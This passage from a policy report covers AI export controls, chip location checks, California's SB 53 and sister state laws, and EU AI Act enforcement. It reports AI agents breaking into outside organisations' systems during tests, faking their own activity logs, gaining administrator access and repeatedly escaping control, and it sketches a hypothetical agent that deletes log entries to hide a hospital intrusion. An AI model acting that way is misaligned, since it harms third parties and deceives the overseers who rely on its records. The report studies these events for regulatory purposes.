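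| The government also takes back the $3 million profit | 13% |
| BIS settles for a fine equal to the value of the goods | 30% |
| Scarcity in China doubles the profit to $6 million | 30% |
| The seller is a shell company with only $2 million that anyone can seize | No chance is high enough |

The last row matters most for smuggling. A smuggling company's owners can move its profit elsewhere and let it go bankrupt, so a larger maximum fine would not deter them. Prison is a better deterrent, if the United States can arrest them. Fines and export bans work better on established manufacturers and data centres, which have assets to lose and need to keep buying chips.

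The figures above allow only a rough estimate of the chance of being caught. The three cases in the table involve about $3 billion of goods. If China has received a million restricted chips at about $50,000 each, the total is $50 billion, and prosecutors have brought charges over 6% of it. Measured against only the $11 billion in the 2026 trade figures, the share is 27%, but this overstates the risk because the cases go back to earlier years. One case also makes up most of the $3 billion, so the typical smuggler probably faces a much lower risk, and charges don't always lead to penalties. On this evidence, fines alone probably don't deter smugglers.

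The November rule works faster because it frightens lenders and suppliers. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule. Some of those customers may have had no ties to China.

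### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

The most direct evidence comes from the developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. He wanted the ban lifted, so he had a reason to complain. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model is more persuasive because it concerns a specific weakness. The company wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it.

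China also has much less computing power than the United States. In May 2025 Epoch AI put the American share of the world's known AI computing clusters at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. These figures are old for a fast-moving industry, and they understate what Chinese developers can use, because smugglers hide their clusters and chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. The American lead also has causes other than export controls, such as American companies' much larger investments.

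Chinese models are still close enough to worry American officials. Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in the joint British and American test of hacking ability, but it was strong enough to prompt the BIS review of rented chips. It is hard to tell how much of such a gap is due to the controls. Distillation narrows it regardless of which chips a developer has, and a developer with less money or experience would lag further behind even with unlimited chips.

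China's own chips are the main long-term limit on the policy. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If SemiAnalysis is right about the trade figures, smugglers may be bringing in a similar number each year, and Nvidia's chips are generally faster. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. Critics argue that scarcity guarantees Huawei customers and so speeds up the industry that would make the controls useless. The January policy on H200s partly reflects this argument, because it lets Chinese developers keep buying American chips one step behind the best.

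The evidence suggests that the controls have made large training runs in China harder and more expensive without keeping Chinese developers far from the frontier. The effect of strict controls is much less clear, because Chinese developers could rent chips legally until November and buy smuggled ones throughout. If the new rule holds, the next year will be a better test. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and serve users from data centres abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The clearest sign that the rule had worked would be newly trained Chinese models falling further behind the frontier with no similar change in investment.

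### Location checks in chips

Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling by locating its chips. In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton proposed a law that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 3 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow answer alone doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes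 delays.

Such a check would have exposed the replica servers in the New York case, since a dummy has no key to sign with. It would also be far cheaper than sending inspectors to every site, and inspectors could concentrate on chips that stopped responding.

Customers may object to a chip that reports to an American company. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and the company replied that its chips had none. The following month it argued that kill switches and backdoors would help hackers. A location check requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, but buyers have to trust that the software does nothing else, and those who don't may buy from Huawei instead.

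Smugglers can also try to evade the checks by disconnecting the chips from the internet, refusing to install the software, or extracting the secret key and using it to answer the checks from a computer in Malaysia. A rule could require chips to stop working after several missed checks, which would defeat the first two methods. But a fault in this kill switch could shut down the servers of a lawful user, such as a hospital.

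Location checks don't reveal who is using a rented chip. A server in Malaysia passes the check whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing, so BIS would still need the data centre's customer records to enforce the November rule.

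## Publishing frameworks and reporting incidents under US state law

Chip controls limit who can train a frontier model, but they don't require companies that have the chips to disclose what their models can do or what goes wrong with them. Three states have passed laws that require some of this disclosure, but so far only California's SB 53 has taken effect, in January 2026.

### What a developer must do in California

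A large developer must first publish a safety framework. According to the text of the act in AGORA's archive, the framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the danger that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

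The framework deals only with "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that this definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage.

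The company must then follow its framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. It must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer's report must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and any role that outside evaluators played. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years so that investigators can ask for it.

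Every three months, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of its risk assessments for models used inside the company. The developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" instead, and the act gives the office no express power to refuse it.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The act recognises four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
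- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a model's weights under the first category unless someone was hurt, even if the model were the most capable in the world.

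The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. These reports are exempt from California's public records law.

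The $1 million maximum penalty per violation applies only to large developers. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. Penalties for several violations could total more, but the act has no rule for counting violations.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Since California has no inspectors for these duties, it depends heavily on employees to report breaches. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain managers. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.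 Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors every quarter.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are weakest in their coverage, which is limited to employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A sales engineer who saw managers ignore a failed safety test would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but it may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

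### New York and Illinois

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. The laws differ more in their deadlines and in whether they require outside checks.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
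| Deadline for an ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | See the signed act |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | See the signed act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | See the signed act |

New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced the 72-hour deadline and the penalties when she signed the original bill in December 2025. Illinois legislators changed their bill during its passage, so the signed act is a more reliable source for its deadline and penalties than earlier summaries.

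### The first year of SB 53

The first public allegation of a breach came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that the company's own framework required for such a model, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

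OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and admitted it had no definitive test for autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the wording ambiguous.

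The ambiguity gives OpenAI only a partial defence. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant when OpenAI released the model. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

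On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack in July "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been injured, so only the deception category could apply. Examining that category in July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the models had deceived OpenAI, and that the test, which measured hacking, was not designed to provoke deception. But they doubted that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

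Evidence on the first point became much stronger after Snow spoke, when outside investigators reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The third condition is still disputable, though an attack by hundreds of unsupervised agents is close to one of the act's examples of catastrophic risk. Cal OES maintained in September that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the other incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed by then or that reporters had uncovered.

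Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where companies and the public can file reports, but there is no public count of reports filed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A low count would be hard to interpret anyway, because it could mean that companies had few serious incidents, that they hid some, or that the definition excluded some.

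In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under nuisance and unfair competition law. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. These allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. An SB 53 violation could still matter in the case because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that other laws forbid.

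Bonta also had a practical reason to use the older laws. SB 53 allows only a capped penalty, but he is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these events may have been minor, but a law meant to inform the state about loss of control did not clearly require developers to report events that caused no injury. The state learned the number from an investigation that began after a highly publicised attack.

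In August, OpenAI proposed strengthening the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The proposal would define these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would probably include the Hugging Face attack, but it would exclude another event in Bonta's complaint, in which agents obtained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems, because no third party was involved. The proposal would improve the law, but it would leave out some of the clearest warnings that a developer is losing control.

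### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose a large developer in California is testing an unreleased coding model on Monday 1 March 2027, when all three laws are in force. The model can use the internet, and one of its agents breaks into the network of a hospital in Buffalo, New York.

| Time | What the company learns | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 (hour 0) | The agent's activity log has gaps | No clear duty to report, since a software fault could explain the gaps |
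| Monday 15:00 (hour 6) | The agent deleted entries to hide the break-in | The deception category may apply in all three states, if the event shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Monday 19:00 (hour 10) | The agent has changed the settings of drug pumps, and patients are in danger | California's 24-hour duty applies if the event already counts as a critical safety incident |
| Tuesday 05:00 (hour 20) | A wrong dose has injured a patient | Loss of control has caused bodily injury, so the event meets the definition in all three states |

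At hour 10, the company knows that patients could die, but its lawyers can argue that SB 53 doesn't yet require it to warn anyone. The 24-hour duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require harm to have already happened. The company's duty therefore depends on the fourth category, which applies only if a deceptive agent in one hospital shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

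| Duty | Deadline if the deception counts | Deadline if only the injury counts |
|---|---|---|
| California, warning to an authority | Tuesday 19:00 (hour 34) | Wednesday 05:00 (hour 44), if patients are still in imminent danger |
| New York, incident report | Thursday 15:00 (hour 78) | Friday 05:00 (hour 92) |
| California, report to Cal OES | 16 March | 17 March |

The report to New York would thus be due well over a week before the one to Cal OES, even though the developer is in California. If the hospital had been in Nevada, New York might not have received a report, because its law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Applying the Illinois definition at each hour leads to the same conclusions, and the developer would also have to meet that state's deadline. Because Illinois requires audits, an outsider could also later examine how the company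 handled the incident.

The company should call the hospital immediately, whatever the lawyers decide. It should then send the same short report to every state by the earliest deadline. California lets developers amend a report, so filing early has little downside.

### What California still has to decide

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues also lists the level of detail in frameworks and the triage of incident reports among California's important early decisions. The group knows the subject well, but one writer now works at Cal OES, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI, all of which have a stake in those decisions.

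The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why detail in a framework matters. If OpenAI's framework had defined long-range autonomy and named a test for it, outsiders could have compared the result with the rule. But a precise promise is easier to break, and SB 53 penalises the breach, which gives companies an incentive to be vague. California could reduce that incentive by requiring companies to name their tests and the results that trigger each safeguard, while letting them choose the tests.

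Triage will matter more if the legislature widens the definition of an incident. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, Cal OES would receive 400 reports and need to find the few that called for urgent action. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice first, with details later or on request, and combine less serious events in periodic reports. They also want agencies to have the power to refine the reporting rules, because nobody can list every informative kind of event in advance. SB 53 lets Cal OES make rules only about accepting equivalent federal standards.

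It is also unclear who will verify companies' reports. Cal OES must review their incident reports, but the act gives it no power to inspect a laboratory or demand records. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but these have had limited success so far. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Until California can evaluate models itself, state officials are unlikely to notice when a report is misleading.

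### State evidence or a patchwork

Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's law can give federal policymakers real-world evidence about what works. Differences between the states' laws could provide more. From 2027, researchers will be able to compare the quality of reports due in three days with that of reports due in fifteen, and see whether Illinois's audits find problems that the other two states miss.

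So far, SB 53 has produced less evidence than its supporters hoped. Its most useful result may be to show that its definition of an incident, which New York and Illinois have copied, is too narrow. Secrecy also limits what others can learn. California's first annual summary of incidents will be anonymised and aggregated, and Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict sharing companies' internal-use assessments. Information about a dangerous unreleased model is of little use if it stays with a state agency that cannot act on it.

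Critics of state-by-state regulation argue that a national industry should have one set of rules. CSIS warns that states disagree on definitions and scope, and that such details have often blocked legislation. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed California's stricter 2024 bill, told Mission Local that it is better to regulate at the federal level. For the three laws already enacted, though, the duplication looks modest, because they share a definition of an incident and a company can meet both known deadlines by following the shorter one. There would be a much stronger reason to override the laws if obeying one state meant disobeying another, but neither the deadlines nor the audit duty creates such a conflict.

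Under pre-emption, a valid federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress has not passed such a law for frontier AI. The three main bills before it would leave stronger state laws in place, while the draft Anthropic circulated would have displaced some of them.

The Trump administration has tried other ways to override state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force that Trump created in December 2025 has to persuade courts that particular laws are invalid. The Federal Communications Commission has also considered using its regulatory powers to override them. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) reports that California's attorney general joined 23 others in opposing the idea. Any such rule would need a basis in a statute, and Congress wrote the commission's main statute to regulate communications,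 not AI models.

SB 53 already offers a way to avoid duplicate incident reports without pre-emption. Cal OES can designate a federal standard that is substantially equivalent to California's incident-reporting rules or stricter, and a developer that follows that standard then satisfies California's rules. Breaking the federal standard would count as a violation of SB 53, so California could still enforce it. Congress could use the same approach nationally by setting a minimum standard before it removes any state duty. If it pre-empted the state laws first, no US law written for frontier AI would require developers to report an incident, even one that had injured someone.

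## Investigating and fining developers under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, require changes and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). These powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

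By early December, the Commission had sent formal requests for information, but there was no publicly known evaluation, order or fine.

### The steps from first contact to a fine

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | Ask questions or hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer | The developer may decline |
| Request for information | Demand the documents that the Act requires, and anything else needed to assess compliance | The request must give its purpose and a deadline |
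| Evaluation | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do it | The information received must be insufficient, or there must be a systemic risk to investigate |
| Request for measures | Require the developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk | An evaluation must first have raised serious concern, if the aim is to reduce a systemic risk |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Limit sales of the model in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
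| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, and has a right to reply first |

The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the Commission investigate before it opens formal proceedings. They also let it order a developer to keep a model off the market before then if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. The US Commerce Department met no such published test when it restricted Fable 5 in June. To do the same, the Commission would have had to name a duty that Anthropic had probably broken, and a jailbreak might not have been enough.

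When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand the weights, the source code and the same access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, so that the developer cannot learn the tests and train the model to pass them. British and American government testers get this kind of access only if the developer agrees.

The Commission can close a case without a fine if the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk and the Commission makes that promise legally binding. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks the promise. If the case isn't closed this way, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus evidence, and can ask to see the Commission's file.

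The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Developers of older models also have more time to comply. According to PPC Land, full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

### What the Act requires and what signing the Code changes

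Every provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the EU market, must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, Article 55 adds four duties:

- Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks.
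- Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

Systemic risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to a Commission statement quoted in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). The Act's duties are broader than California's because they have no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

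The Act does not specify how to carry out an evaluation or how secure a data centre must be. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns the Article 55 duties, so it matters to just a few companies.

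The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code:

- **Large technology companies:** Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow.
- **AI developers:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias and WRITER.
- **Other technology and telecoms companies:** Almawave, Fastweb and LINAGORA.

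xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and is not on the list, nor are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but developers have the same duties under the Act either way. In an investigation, a signatory can defend itself by showing that it followed the code, whereas a company that hasn't signed must convince officials that its own methods are adequate. When the first companies signed, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act does require the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

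Signing can also make a case easier for the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to follow specific practices, so officials can check the companies' records against those practices without first arguing about what "assess and reduce systemic risks" means.

### The first formal requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first information requests. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission has not published the list of recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that Chinese companies were among them.

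Reports differ on which companies were asked about safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, says that more than 30 companies got questions about copyright, while only some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety. Reuters later described the first round to more than 30 companies as being about safety and security. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which fits better with Euractiv's version.

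Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered:

- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including through the physical security of their infrastructure;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Some developers got no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

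#### What "simple" means

The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". The phrase comes from EU competition law, where a company may ignore a simple request without penalty, but the Commission can fine it up to 1% of turnover if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. The Commission has to issue a formal decision to compel an answer.

The AI Act doesn't make this distinction. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request for information and for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Euractiv reports that the Commission would follow up an unanswered request with a second one, and could fine the company if it still did not answer. The Act doesn't appear to require this second request, which looks like a courtesy to the company.

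A wrong answer is the greater risk for a company. It can bring the same maximum fine as a breach of the safety duties, three times the percentage that competition law sets for wrong answers. Suppose a developer with €20 billion in turnover carelessly tells the AI Office that none of its test environments can reach the internet, and one of them can. The fine for that answer alone could reach €600 million, even if the test itself broke no rule. The company's lawyers therefore need to check each answer with the engineers who run the systems.

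### The summer incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agent had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Officials said at the time that they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally".

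Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting recounted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Neither the Commission nor the companies have published them, so outsiders cannot tell what was missing.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told Reuters that the AI Act could deal with rogue AI systems. The same day, she told the Act's scientific panel, independent experts who advise the Commission, that the requests covered the isolation of models during testing. In Dublin on the 14th, she said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as adding that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow them. She did not name the two companies in that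 speech.

The Commission then asked both companies for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents is a good one, given how many losses of control OpenAI has reportedly admitted to in California.

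On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing" the replies. Opening proceedings would start the process that can end in a fine, but would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

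### Does the Act cover research before release?

Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts some research, so lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can punish the companies.

#### The case for the exemption

As adopted in 2024, Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion, and that a company becomes a provider only by putting a model on the market. If there is no model and no provider in the legal sense, Article 55 binds no one.

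The companies could also argue that a regulator should not impose fines of hundreds of millions of euros under an unclear rule. EU courts require the law to define an offence clearly enough for a company to know in advance what it must not do.

#### The case against it

Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, which carries the Reuters interview, reports Virkkunen's view that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle. The Act's text gives this view some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. The preamble also calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market. These passages would have little effect if the duties began only at release. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources likewise said the incidents could count as a failure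 of risk assessment during internal research.

The companies' conduct may help the Commission a little. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. A company can notify the EU as a precaution without accepting that the Act applies, but having done so would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue later that the attack was outside the AI Office's authority.

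Under Article 2(8), the exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agent reached the internet. This argument is weaker, because the Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to break into other companies.

#### Which model was in the test

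The answer may depend on what happened to the model:

| Model in the test | Effect on the case |
|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | The exemption for work before release does not apply |
| Released later | The Commission can argue that the provider should have assessed risks from the model's development |
| Never released | The company has its best defence, because it never became the provider of that model |

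Even in the last case, the Commission could investigate the developer's other models. If a badly isolated test runs on the same network that holds the weights of a model the developer sells, an escaped agent might reach those weights. The Commission could then argue that the developer had failed to protect the released model, as Article 55 clearly requires.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine under Article 101 took effect only on 2 August 2026, after both companies had disclosed the incidents. Their lawyers would probably argue that the Commission cannot fine a company for conduct that predates that power. The Commission could reply that the duties already existed, or could base its case on failures that continued after 2 August.

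The Commission has the better argument on whether it may question the two companies, since both sell models with systemic risk in the EU and it needs to know how they manage that risk. A fine for the July break-ins themselves would be much harder to defend in court. A fine for poor safeguards after 2 August, or for a false answer to the Commission's requests, would be easier to defend.

If the companies win this argument, the Act will have a serious gap. Developers often test models with some safeguards off, so an agent can be most dangerous when the developer has the fewest duties. The American state laws avoid this because their definitions depend on training rather than release. The EU could close the gap by limiting the exemption to tests that stay inside the developer's own systems.

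### Working out the fine

The maximum fine is the higher of two amounts:

maximum = the larger of 3% × worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

The fixed amount of €15 million equals 3% of turnover when turnover is €500 million (15 million ÷ 0.03), so the fixed amount applies below that turnover and the percentage applies above it.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
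|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The fines of up to 7% that some reports mention are for AI practices that the Act bans, not for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. A small company that sent one document late is therefore very unlikely to be fined 30% of its turnover. But however dangerous its model, a laboratory with almost no sales cannot be fined more than €15 million for a breach, even if it has raised billions from investors.

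The percentage applies to turnover in the preceding financial year. If the Commission follows its practice in competition cases, that will be the year before its decision, not the year of the breach. If a developer's turnover grew from €10 billion to €20 billion during an investigation, its maximum fine would double from €300 million to €600 million. Fast-growing companies therefore have a reason to settle early by offering binding commitments.

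For a large developer, losing access to the EU market could cost much more than a fine. Suppose the company with €20 billion in turnover earns €5 billion of that a year in the EU. If it had to withdraw all its models from the EU for more than about 44 days (600 ÷ 5,000 × 365), it would lose more in revenue than the maximum fine of €600 million. A withdrawal would also hurt European customers, so the Commission would probably save it for urgent dangers.

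### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first requests only 22 days after its powers began. But by 4 December, more than four months after both companies had disclosed the incidents, it still had not opened formal proceedings. That is slow for an industry in which a leading developer may release several models in a year. The US Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within three days of its release. This comparison makes the US look better than it should, because Commerce acted without publishing its evidence, while the Commission will have to defend its decision in court. Criticism of the Commission would be fairer if it had found an urgent danger and not used its emergency power, but there is no public sign that it found one.

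The AI Office is large for a body of its kind but has a lot of work. Before its new powers took effect, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. McNeil reports that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, or about one for each company that received a request in August. They also have to handle complaints, whistleblower reports and, if the Commission opens them, two investigations of companies with far more engineers and lawyers.

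The Commission can also draw on the scientific panel's 60 members and hire independent experts, but it is still building its ability to test models. The panel did not meet in person until 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In its *Call for participants*, the AI Office asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

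The Commission's access to evidence has improved the most, at least formally. Earlier in the year, it relied on developers to give access voluntarily. IAPP reported that OpenAI had offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to provide access to Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said at the time that the EU would "ensure" access, if needed, once its powers began in August. The Commission can now demand access and interview a company's staff.

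So far, however, the Commission has publicly confirmed only written questions, which companies answer by describing their own conduct. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the Future Society and other groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They called for the EU to develop ways to verify claims about computing power and test results. The threat of a fine for false answers helps only if officials can discover that an answer is false. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the AI Office should ask for the agents' original activity logs and interview the engineers who ran the tests. Because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs, it should also compare those logs with network records from Hugging Face and the other organisations affected.

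## Using outside auditors and reviewers

The AI Office can demand a developer's records but has few staff to examine them, and federal testers in the United States see only what a developer agrees to show them. Outside auditors and reviewers could do part of this work. An auditor compares what a company does with an existing standard. A reviewer, often called an evaluator, does less strictly defined work, such as testing a model or judging whether a company's report supports its conclusions.

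### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

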